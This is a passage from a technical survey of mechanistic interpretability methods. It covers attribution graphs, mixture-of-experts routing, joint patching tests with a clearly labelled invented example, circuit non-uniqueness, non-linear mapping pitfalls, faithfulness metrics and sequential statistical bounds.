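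An edge represents a contribution calculated with the frozen parts of the model, including attention weights, held fixed. Suppose a feature at "France" has an activation of 3 and holds the information that a head copies to the last token. The head attends to "France" with a weight of 0.6, and its matrices pass on half of the signal, so the edge is 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9. Another feature at "France" only helps the head attend to that token and adds nothing to what it copies, so its edge through this head is 0. If removing this second feature reduces the attention weight to 0.1, the copied signal falls from 0.9 to 0.15, so a feature without an edge can be responsible for most of the effect.

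Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened in the attention patterns. Further experiments found three features for correct answers that play an important part, but the rest of the mechanism is still a guess. Feature-level explanations of attention scores, such as those by Kamath and colleagues, can supply part of the missing explanation.

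Graphs have other limitations. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes at those tokens were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from. By default, graphs also include only active features, although a model may give an answer because something suppressed another feature. Their predictions of an intervention's effects were fairly good for features a few layers later but much worse for features many layers later.

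### What has to stay fixed in an MoE model

In an MoE model, the routing weights also depend on the hidden state, so keeping each edge a simple contribution requires freezing them along with the attention patterns. Even a method that follows small changes in the routing weights keeps the selection of experts fixed. Experts that did not run have no active neurons or features, so they don't appear in the graph.

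The graph then shows what the selected experts contributed, but not why the router selected them or what another expert would have done. It leaves out the effect of a feature that only tips the router towards the right expert, just as it leaves out the effect of the feature that helped the head to find "France".

Splitting the router score into parts could fill this gap. One could add a node for the difference in score between the lowest-scoring selected expert and the highest-scoring unselected one. Each incoming edge would represent one part of that difference, like the column of differences in the earlier table, and could come from a feature or a whole component. Lasy and colleagues' results suggest that many features would contribute to a typical selection, so these edges would also need pruning. The edges would still explain only the selection, and measuring its effect requires forcing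 the other expert to run.

### First graphs of MoE models

Shabalin and Piotrowski included some early graphs of MoE models in their October 2026 paper, which they call a preliminary investigation. They used the experts' neurons as nodes instead of transcoder features. One reason to do so is that MoE layers already have many neurons. A layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584, while a typical transcoder for a model of that size would have 262,144 features. When they trained a standard transcoder on one of these layers, its features matched only about a quarter of the neurons.

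They first inspected a few graphs by hand for this model and Qwen3-Coder-Next. In many layers, one expert seemed to dominate, and its neurons in the graph responded to similar themes.

They then measured this on a third model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B. It has 30 layers, each with a shared expert and 128 routed experts, eight of which run for each token. They built graphs for 23 short prompts involving code, other languages, facts, sequences and arithmetic, and added up the influence of each expert's neurons. On average, the two most influential routed experts in a layer accounted for more than half of the total influence of that layer's routed experts.

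They also used the Gini index to measure how unevenly influence was distributed among the experts. The index is 0 when all experts have equal influence and close to 1 when one has nearly all of it. The average was 0.92, compared with 0.62 when they spread each neuron's influence evenly over the eight experts that ran on its token. In layers where every graph had at least 20 neurons from routed experts, the values were 0.88 and 0.55.

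This comparison exaggerates the role of experts. If one neuron has 60% of the influence in a layer, the expert that contains it must have at least 60%, even if neurons with related roles are scattered at random. A baseline that spreads influence evenly doesn't account for this effect. A fairer baseline would assign each neuron to one of the eight experts at random.

The routed experts may also matter little in these graphs. In most layers, they had at most about half of the total influence, and the shared expert had the rest. Two experts with just over half of the routed influence might then have only about a quarter of the layer's total. In the last five layers, no neurons from routed experts remained after pruning. Shabalin and Piotrowski say this could be a problem with how the graphs are built, or routed experts could be less important in some layers.

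The influence in these graphs is calculated by attribution, and the results do not include removing any expert. Removing the dominant expert on each prompt, then comparing the damage with that from removing another expert selected for the same token, would show whether the concentration is real. In Lu and colleagues' patching experiments, one expert stood out in Qwen3 but not in Mixtral, which suggests that the answer will depend on the model.

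## Testing a combined account against its rivals

A set of patching results usually fits more than one account of how an MoE model recalls a fact. When the model recalls a country's capital, for example, attention might move information about the country to the last token, where an expert converts it into the capital. Or earlier layers might already have computed the capital, and the expert only strengthens its representation. To choose between such accounts, researchers need experiments for which the accounts predict different results.

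### A procedure for factual recall

1. State the contrast, such as Paris rather than Rome, and the set of prompts it covers.
2. Search for sites on one half of the prompts. These are the layers, token positions, heads and experts whose patches change the logit difference.
3. Propose what the model represents, moves and computes at those sites.
4. Predict the results of intervening on several sites at once, both for the proposed account and for its rivals.
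5. Run these interventions on the other half of the prompts, along with matched controls.

| Part of the procedure | Status |
|---|---|
| A fixed right answer and foil for each fact | Lu and colleagues used this in two MoE models |
| Choosing layers and experts on some facts and testing them on others | Also part of that study |
| Testing a stated role for a representation or an attention head | Anthropic's researchers did this in separate studies of Claude models |
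| Joint predictions for representation, attention and expert selection | Proposal |
| Held-out tests with matched controls | Published for experts, and a proposal for all three together |

Lu and colleagues' results apply only to facts with single-token answers and a clear enough preference, because they filtered out other facts when collecting prompts. To find 256 facts that qualified, they had to go through 390 for Qwen3 and 581 for Mixtral.

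Splitting the prompts prevents researchers from testing a site on the same facts that made it look important. In Mixtral, layer 19 did best on the facts used for the search, but layer 21 did slightly better on the held-out ones (a rise of 0.496 in the logit difference, compared with 0.457), so it would be wrong to call layer 19 the place where Mixtral recalls facts. The difference between the two models was more stable. It reappeared with 512 facts per model, even though the new held-out set shared only 15 cases with the old one.

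A random split of the prompts can still put France in both halves. If the account includes a learned direction for the country, some countries should appear only in the held-out half. Otherwise the direction may work only for the countries used to train it, and the test would not detect this.

### A joint test with invented numbers

The prompts have to differ in everything the account mentions, including where the heads attend, so changing only the country in "The capital of France is" would not be enough. A better pair would be:

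- Clean: "France and Italy are in Europe. The capital of the first country is"
- Corrupted: "Spain and Italy are in Europe. The capital of the second country is"

The right answers are Paris and Rome. Suppose the search found heads that carry a country's name to the last token, and a group of experts that often run at that token. The test restores three things from the clean run, separately and together: the representation of France at the first country's token, the heads' attention patterns at the last token, and the selection of experts at the last token. The recovery shares in the table are invented, with 0 matching the corrupted run and 1 matching the clean run.

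| Restored | Recovery | Sum of the single effects | Pair interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | 0.2 | | |
| Attention pattern | 0.1 | | |
| Expert selection | 0.1 | | |
| Representation and attention | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Representation and selection | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Attention and selection | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| All three | 1.0 | 0.4 | |

The single effects add up to 0.4 and the pair interactions to 0.3. The remaining 0.3 is a three-way interaction, which appears only when all three are restored. With $R$ for recovery and the letters $r$, $a$ and $s$ for representation, attention and selection, it is

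$$R_{ras} - R_{ra} - R_{rs} - R_{as} + R_r + R_a + R_s = 1.0 - 0.5 - 0.4 - 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3.$$

The interaction between representation and attention makes sense for these prompts. If the first country's token represents France but the heads still read from "Italy", the answer remains Rome. If the heads read from the first country's token but that token represents Spain, the information they read does not favour Paris.

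Patching one factor at a time would be misleading. Attention and selection each recover only 0.1 alone, but removing attention from the fully restored run lowers recovery from 1.0 to 0.4, and removing selection lowers it to 0.5. Dividing each interaction equally among the factors involved gives shares of 0.45 for representation, 0.30 for attention and 0.25 for selection. These shares add up to 1, but the equal division is a convention rather than an experimental result.

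The combined results rule out several simpler accounts:

| Account | Attention alone | Selection alone | Representation and attention | Representation and selection | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented result | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| The three act independently | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Selection has no effect | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Attention acts only by changing the selection | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
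| Every step is indispensable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The account in which every step is indispensable comes closest in one respect, because it predicts complete recovery when all three steps are restored. But it also predicts no recovery when only two are restored, and half of the preference returns without the clean expert selection. The experts that run in the corrupted case, or the heads themselves, must therefore be able to do part of the conversion.

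Controls then narrow down what each factor contributes. To test the selection of experts, one could copy the experts from a clean prompt that begins "Germany and Italy". If they work as well as those from the prompt about France, the selection depends on the type of question, not the country. A suitable control for attention is another head in the same layer that puts similar weight on the first country, and for the representation, a change of equal length in a different direction.

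### Where the three can be set separately

A researcher can set all three factors in a single layer $l$ by changing the hidden state at the first country's token as it enters the layer, then overwriting the heads' attention weights at the last token, then forcing the choice of experts at that same token. The network computes these values in that order, so the researcher can replace each later value, whatever the earlier ones would have made it.

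The factors can also be in different layers, with the representation first, then the heads, then the experts. The attention patterns and expert selections in between must then keep their corrupted values at both token positions. Otherwise, restoring France would also change later patterns and selections, and the 0.2 for "representation alone" would include part of the other two effects.

Some combinations of interventions don't work because one overwrites the effect of another. Replacing the whole hidden state at the last token after layer $l$'s attention overwrites everything the heads added, so patching their attention patterns can no longer affect that token in that layer. Similarly, replacing the state after the experts have run removes any effect of patching the expert selection. Changing the state along only one direction preserves the rest of the heads' output, but still removes any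 effect of attention along that direction.

Researchers should also report whether they copied the routing weights from the clean run, which makes the weights part of the selection, or recomputed them for the forced experts, which makes them depend on the restored representation. The test is worth running twice, once with attention and routing left free after the last patched layer and once with both fixed. In the free version, a later head might read from "Italy" again, because the last token's hidden state still contains the information that the question is about the second country.

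### When the kinds of evidence conflict

A probe may find the country at the last token, but swapping the component along the probe's direction may not change the answer. The next step is to swap a larger set of directions, and then the whole hidden state. If swapping the whole state changes the answer, the probe found the wrong direction or only one of several copies. If it doesn't, the information at that site probably isn't used for this behaviour, and the account should leave it out. A stronger conclusion requires patching from each prompt into the other, because another token may supply the same information.

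When a head attends strongly to "France" but restoring its pattern has no effect, the first thing to check is the vector it copies. This may be close to zero, as it often is for a default target. If the head does copy the country, other heads may copy it too, and removing them all together will show whether any of them matters. In the invented example, restoring attention alone recovers only 0.1, so it could easily seem unused. Restoring it after the other two factors adds 0.6, so a weak effect on its own is not a good reason to drop a head before the joint test.

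An expert that runs on every prompt about capitals may seem unnecessary when researchers remove it and the router selects a replacement. If removing it without a replacement makes the answer worse, the expert belongs in an account of how the model reached its answer, but not in a list of parts the model needs. If the answer gets no worse either way, the expert may still contribute something that later layers make up for when it is removed.

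These conclusions also depend on how small an effect the experiment could have detected, so a finding of "no effect" should be reported with an interval. An estimate of 0.00 ± 0.02 is good evidence that a component hardly matters, while 0.00 ± 0.3 is too imprecise to tell.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

A circuit search returns one subset of a model's connections, but another search may return a different subset that works equally well. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether such differences mean that the model uses different mechanisms. Their main task was to copy a word: the model reads five unrelated words followed by a sixth, then ten others, then the first five again, and must produce the sixth. Because the rule is always the same, they could vary how common the words were in the training data without changing anything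 else.

One study ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It searched each model three times with words from each of four frequency bands and three times with a mixture of all four, which gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of their combined connections, and two from the same band shared only 39%, so word frequency explains very little of the variation between searches.

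Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences had a function by starting with the connections found in all five conditions and adding those found for only one band. The gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on that band, whereas connections that handled rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. In every model except the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions did almost as well as the full circuit.

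The same tests could detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six models, ablation had already shown that copying depended on attention heads and that answering from the table depended on feed-forward layers. The circuits for the two tasks overlapped far less than circuits found repeatedly for the same task, and connections specific to one task did not help with the other.

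The results also depended on whether the test was edge-level or source-level. Suppose a circuit includes the connection from head 3 to head 9. An edge-level test gives only that connection its clean value. A source-level test gives clean values to everything that head 3 sends to later components, including connections that the search rejected. For the connections common to all five conditions, source-level accuracy was 22 percentage points higher than edge-level accuracy in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest. A source-level test can therefore make a published circuit look much more complete than its list of connections is.

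The paper probably goes too far in calling the circuits interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common ones, but circuits for common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. On a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to match a noun, the difference was reversed in four of the five models.

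Connections specific to one band also helped that band by 1.6 to 2.9 points more than the others. This advantage disappeared under zero ablation, which the researchers take as a sign that it came from the resampling method. But zero ablation also brought the three largest models close to zero accuracy, so there was little left to measure. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was 4.8 to 6.9 points but was not statistically significant. There may still be a little real specialisation, and the researchers did not look for it at individual token positions or in features within a component.

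A 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues had already raised the problem. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the study listed every valid explanation of small networks trained on logical functions. It found several error-free circuits, several interpretations of each circuit and several algorithms that matched each network. The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network.

Sun found differences that may be more meaningful. He divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each term, and ranked the connections of Gemma-2-2b by importance for each group. The rankings formed about five clusters. Problems with the longer number first were in a different cluster from those with the longer number second, and in some cases reversing the lengths changed the model's accuracy by more than 20%. This suggests the model treats the two orders differently. However,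 he did not test whether a circuit from one cluster works on problems from another, so the clusters may not correspond to separate mechanisms.

Several sufficient circuits need not be rival explanations, because the full model runs all its connections at once and two subsets may both belong to one mechanism with some redundancy. The copying results fit this view. Removing a circuit's connections reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the rest, so the alternatives were not independent backups. Researchers can reasonably repeat the search, keep the connections that appear in most runs, and test each circuit on the prompts used to find the others.

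The two accounts at the start of this section are rivals even though both include the expert, because they give it different roles. To distinguish them, one could replace the representation of France with that of Italy just before the expert, leaving any representation of Paris unchanged. The expert's output should then favour Rome if it converts countries into capitals, but still favour Paris if it strengthens a capital that is already there.

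### When the mapping is too flexible

The choice of mapping between the network and a high-level model causes a similar problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the mapping is not unique for a given network and high-level model. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable. Causal abstraction allows nonlinear mappings, but researchers usually limit the choice to linear ones, in which a variable corresponds to one or more directions.

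Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is trivial if any reversible mapping is allowed, because a network that solves a task then implements every algorithm for that task whose steps fit the order of its layers. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always have different hidden states, and that at every layer, each possible output can be reached from some hidden state.

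In the proof, a mapping turns each hidden state into two codes, one for the variable and one for everything else. An interchange intervention combines the variable's code from the French run with the other code from the Italian run. No ordinary input produces this combination, so the mapping can translate it into any hidden state, including one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The network then passes the test because the mapping in effect stores the correct answers.

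Experiments showed that such mappings can be learned. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for the indirect-object task with one internal variable, the order of the names. Using an eight-layer network as the mapping, they got near-perfect interchange accuracy on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model at every stage of training, and even before training began. The model started to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps. Linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

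The best reply, from the same paper, is that the theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists for the inputs in question, not that it works on new ones. The learned mapping had low accuracy when the test prompts contained only names absent from training. This is a good reason to test factual recall on unseen countries. Another check, similar to control tasks for probes, is to train the same mapping on an untrained copy of the model. Accuracy that the untrained copy also reaches deserves little credit.

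Another reply is to keep the restriction to linear mappings. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. This supports starting with linear mappings, although researchers who mostly search for linear representations are less likely to find non-linear ones. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, but concede they know of no principled way to balance a mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

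Linear mappings can also pass the test for a variable the model does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a variable that no competent model should use, one that makes the verb singular after "man" and plural after "woman". In Pythia-1b, they found a mapping that passed the test by linking a direction that separates the two nouns to an unrelated direction that controls the verb's number. The mapping was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, adding a linear change in two dimensions. Rotations alone had a weaker effect. The direction that controls the verb can be one the model uses in ordinary runs, unlike the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described, so a check for unusual hidden states could miss the problem.

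Sutter and colleagues found a less obvious case in Llama-3.1-8B, on two-digit addition. The variable was whether the ones digits add up to more than 9 and so require carrying a one. Switching it off should change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible mapping succeeded. Removing the two dimensions that the mapping used lowered accuracy on ordinary problems only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left accuracy at 99.1% on average.

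They concede that other components may have compensated for the removal. This case is also less clear than the one about gender, because a carried one should affect the tens digit. But a second check supports the same conclusion. They moved hidden states within the two dimensions and recorded where the answer changed. For a genuine representation of grammatical number, singular and plural prompts were already in the regions that produce the matching verbs. For the carried one, prompts with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, and the answer changed along the other.

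A combined account offers some protection against such mappings because it must also predict how the effect changes when attention or expert selection is held fixed. Training a mapping only to produce the right final answer does not train it to match these results. Researchers should still freeze the mapping before the joint test and check whether removing its directions damages the clean run.

### How researchers score a claim

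"Faithfulness" usually means how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit has corrupted values. Bayat Makou and colleagues measure it by the KL divergence between the two output distributions, while many others use the share of the logit difference that the circuit preserves. Preserving 90% of the logit difference doesn't correspond to a particular KL divergence.

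| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | How close the circuit's output is to the full model's |
| Sufficiency | Accuracy when only the circuit has clean values |
| Necessity | Accuracy when only the circuit has corrupted values; low accuracy means the circuit is necessary |
| Minimality | The share of the model's connections in the circuit |
| Completeness | Whether removing parts of the circuit affects it as much as it affects the full model |

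A faithful circuit can still leave out important parts, so Wang, Variengien and colleagues also tested for completeness in their 2022 work on the indirect-object circuit. They removed the same components from the circuit and the full model and compared the results. Suppose a model has a logit difference of 4 if it has head A, head B or both, and −1 if it has neither. A circuit with only A scores 4, the same as the full model. Removing A drops the circuit to −1 but leaves the model at 4, because the model still has B. The gap of 5 shows that the circuit is incomplete. One search could return A and another B, and both circuits would be faithful. Checking every subset of a large circuit is impractical, so researchers test a sample.

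In an MoE model, researchers must also choose whether to fix the routing or leave it free. Corrupting everything outside a circuit changes the routers' inputs, so free routers may select experts that are not in the circuit. Fixing the routing to match the clean run prevents this, but the score then doesn't measure whether the circuit explains how experts are selected. Researchers should therefore use free routing to test a circuit that is meant to explain selection as well.

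Aaron Mueller and colleagues published the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to compare methods on common tasks. One part tests how well methods find circuits, and the other tests how well they find the variables of a given high-level model. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, a version of attribution patching with integrated gradients has the best average score for circuits. But a good average on a benchmark does not guarantee a good circuit for a new task. When they used this kind of method on the copying task, circuits as small as ACDC's kept only 2–15% of the model's accuracy in models above 160 million parameters, while ACDC's kept 79–99%.

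MIB's variables include the carried one in two-digit addition. A method that found the mapping from *Parasite Features* would do better than rotations on this variable, even though the model hardly seems to depend on the dimensions that mapping uses. A claim should therefore have to pass tests of necessity as well as succeed on the benchmark's interventions.

### Statistical bounds on intervention results

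All these scores are averages over a limited number of prompts and interventions. Researchers often look at the results as they come in and stop when the average seems convincing, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. Asiaee proposed certified interventional fidelity as a remedy in 2026.

1. State which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and choose a score between 0 and 1.
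2. Draw an input and an intervention at random, run the model and record the score.
3. After each test, update an interval for the true average. The method guarantees with 95% confidence that every interval in the sequence contains it.
4. Stop once the lower end of the interval is above the required value, or when the budget runs out.

The more efficient version of the method is based on betting. For each possible average $m$, one imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether the next score $Y_t$ will be above or below $m$. After each test, the gambler's money changes by a factor of

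$$1 + \lambda_t\,(Y_t - m),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size and direction of the bet, chosen before the score is known. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The interval therefore excludes every $m$ for which the gambler has reached 20. If the scores vary little, wrong values of $m$ drop out quickly.

Researchers can also concentrate on interventions where they expect the account to fail, as long as they still draw some from the original distribution and reweight the scores accordingly. This helps find counterexamples but can slow confirmation. In one experiment on an image classifier, it took 131 tests instead of 64 to confirm that a simplified network agreed with the original at least 90% of the time.

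Asiaee measured how much of the logit difference returned after restoring circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The betting method confirmed an average recovery of at least 0.90 for each circuit with about 100 to 120 tests. A simpler bound, which ignores how much the scores vary, required almost 2,000 tests for the larger circuits and could not confirm the result for the smaller ones within 2,000.

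The three-way interaction in the invented example would be harder to estimate precisely. With 128 held-out facts, as in the study by Lu and colleagues, the simple bound for when the number of tests is fixed in advance gives average recovery to within ±0.12. The interaction combines seven recoveries and can range from −3 to 4, so the same bound gives ±0.84, which is too wide to detect an effect of 0.3. The betting method may give a much narrower interval if the interaction is similar across facts. Cutting recoveries off at 0 and 1 could also distort the interaction, so choosing wider limits in advance would be safer. Testing several sites or accounts requires a further correction, such as dividing the permitted 5% error among them.

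Asiaee states that the method bounds the size of an effect but cannot show that an explanation is right. In his circuits, for example, restoring only three late heads recovered 0.964 of the logit difference, and restoring 13 recovered 0.972. The late heads' clean values already include what earlier heads contributed, so even a very precise recovery score does little to distinguish a three-head account from a 13-head one.
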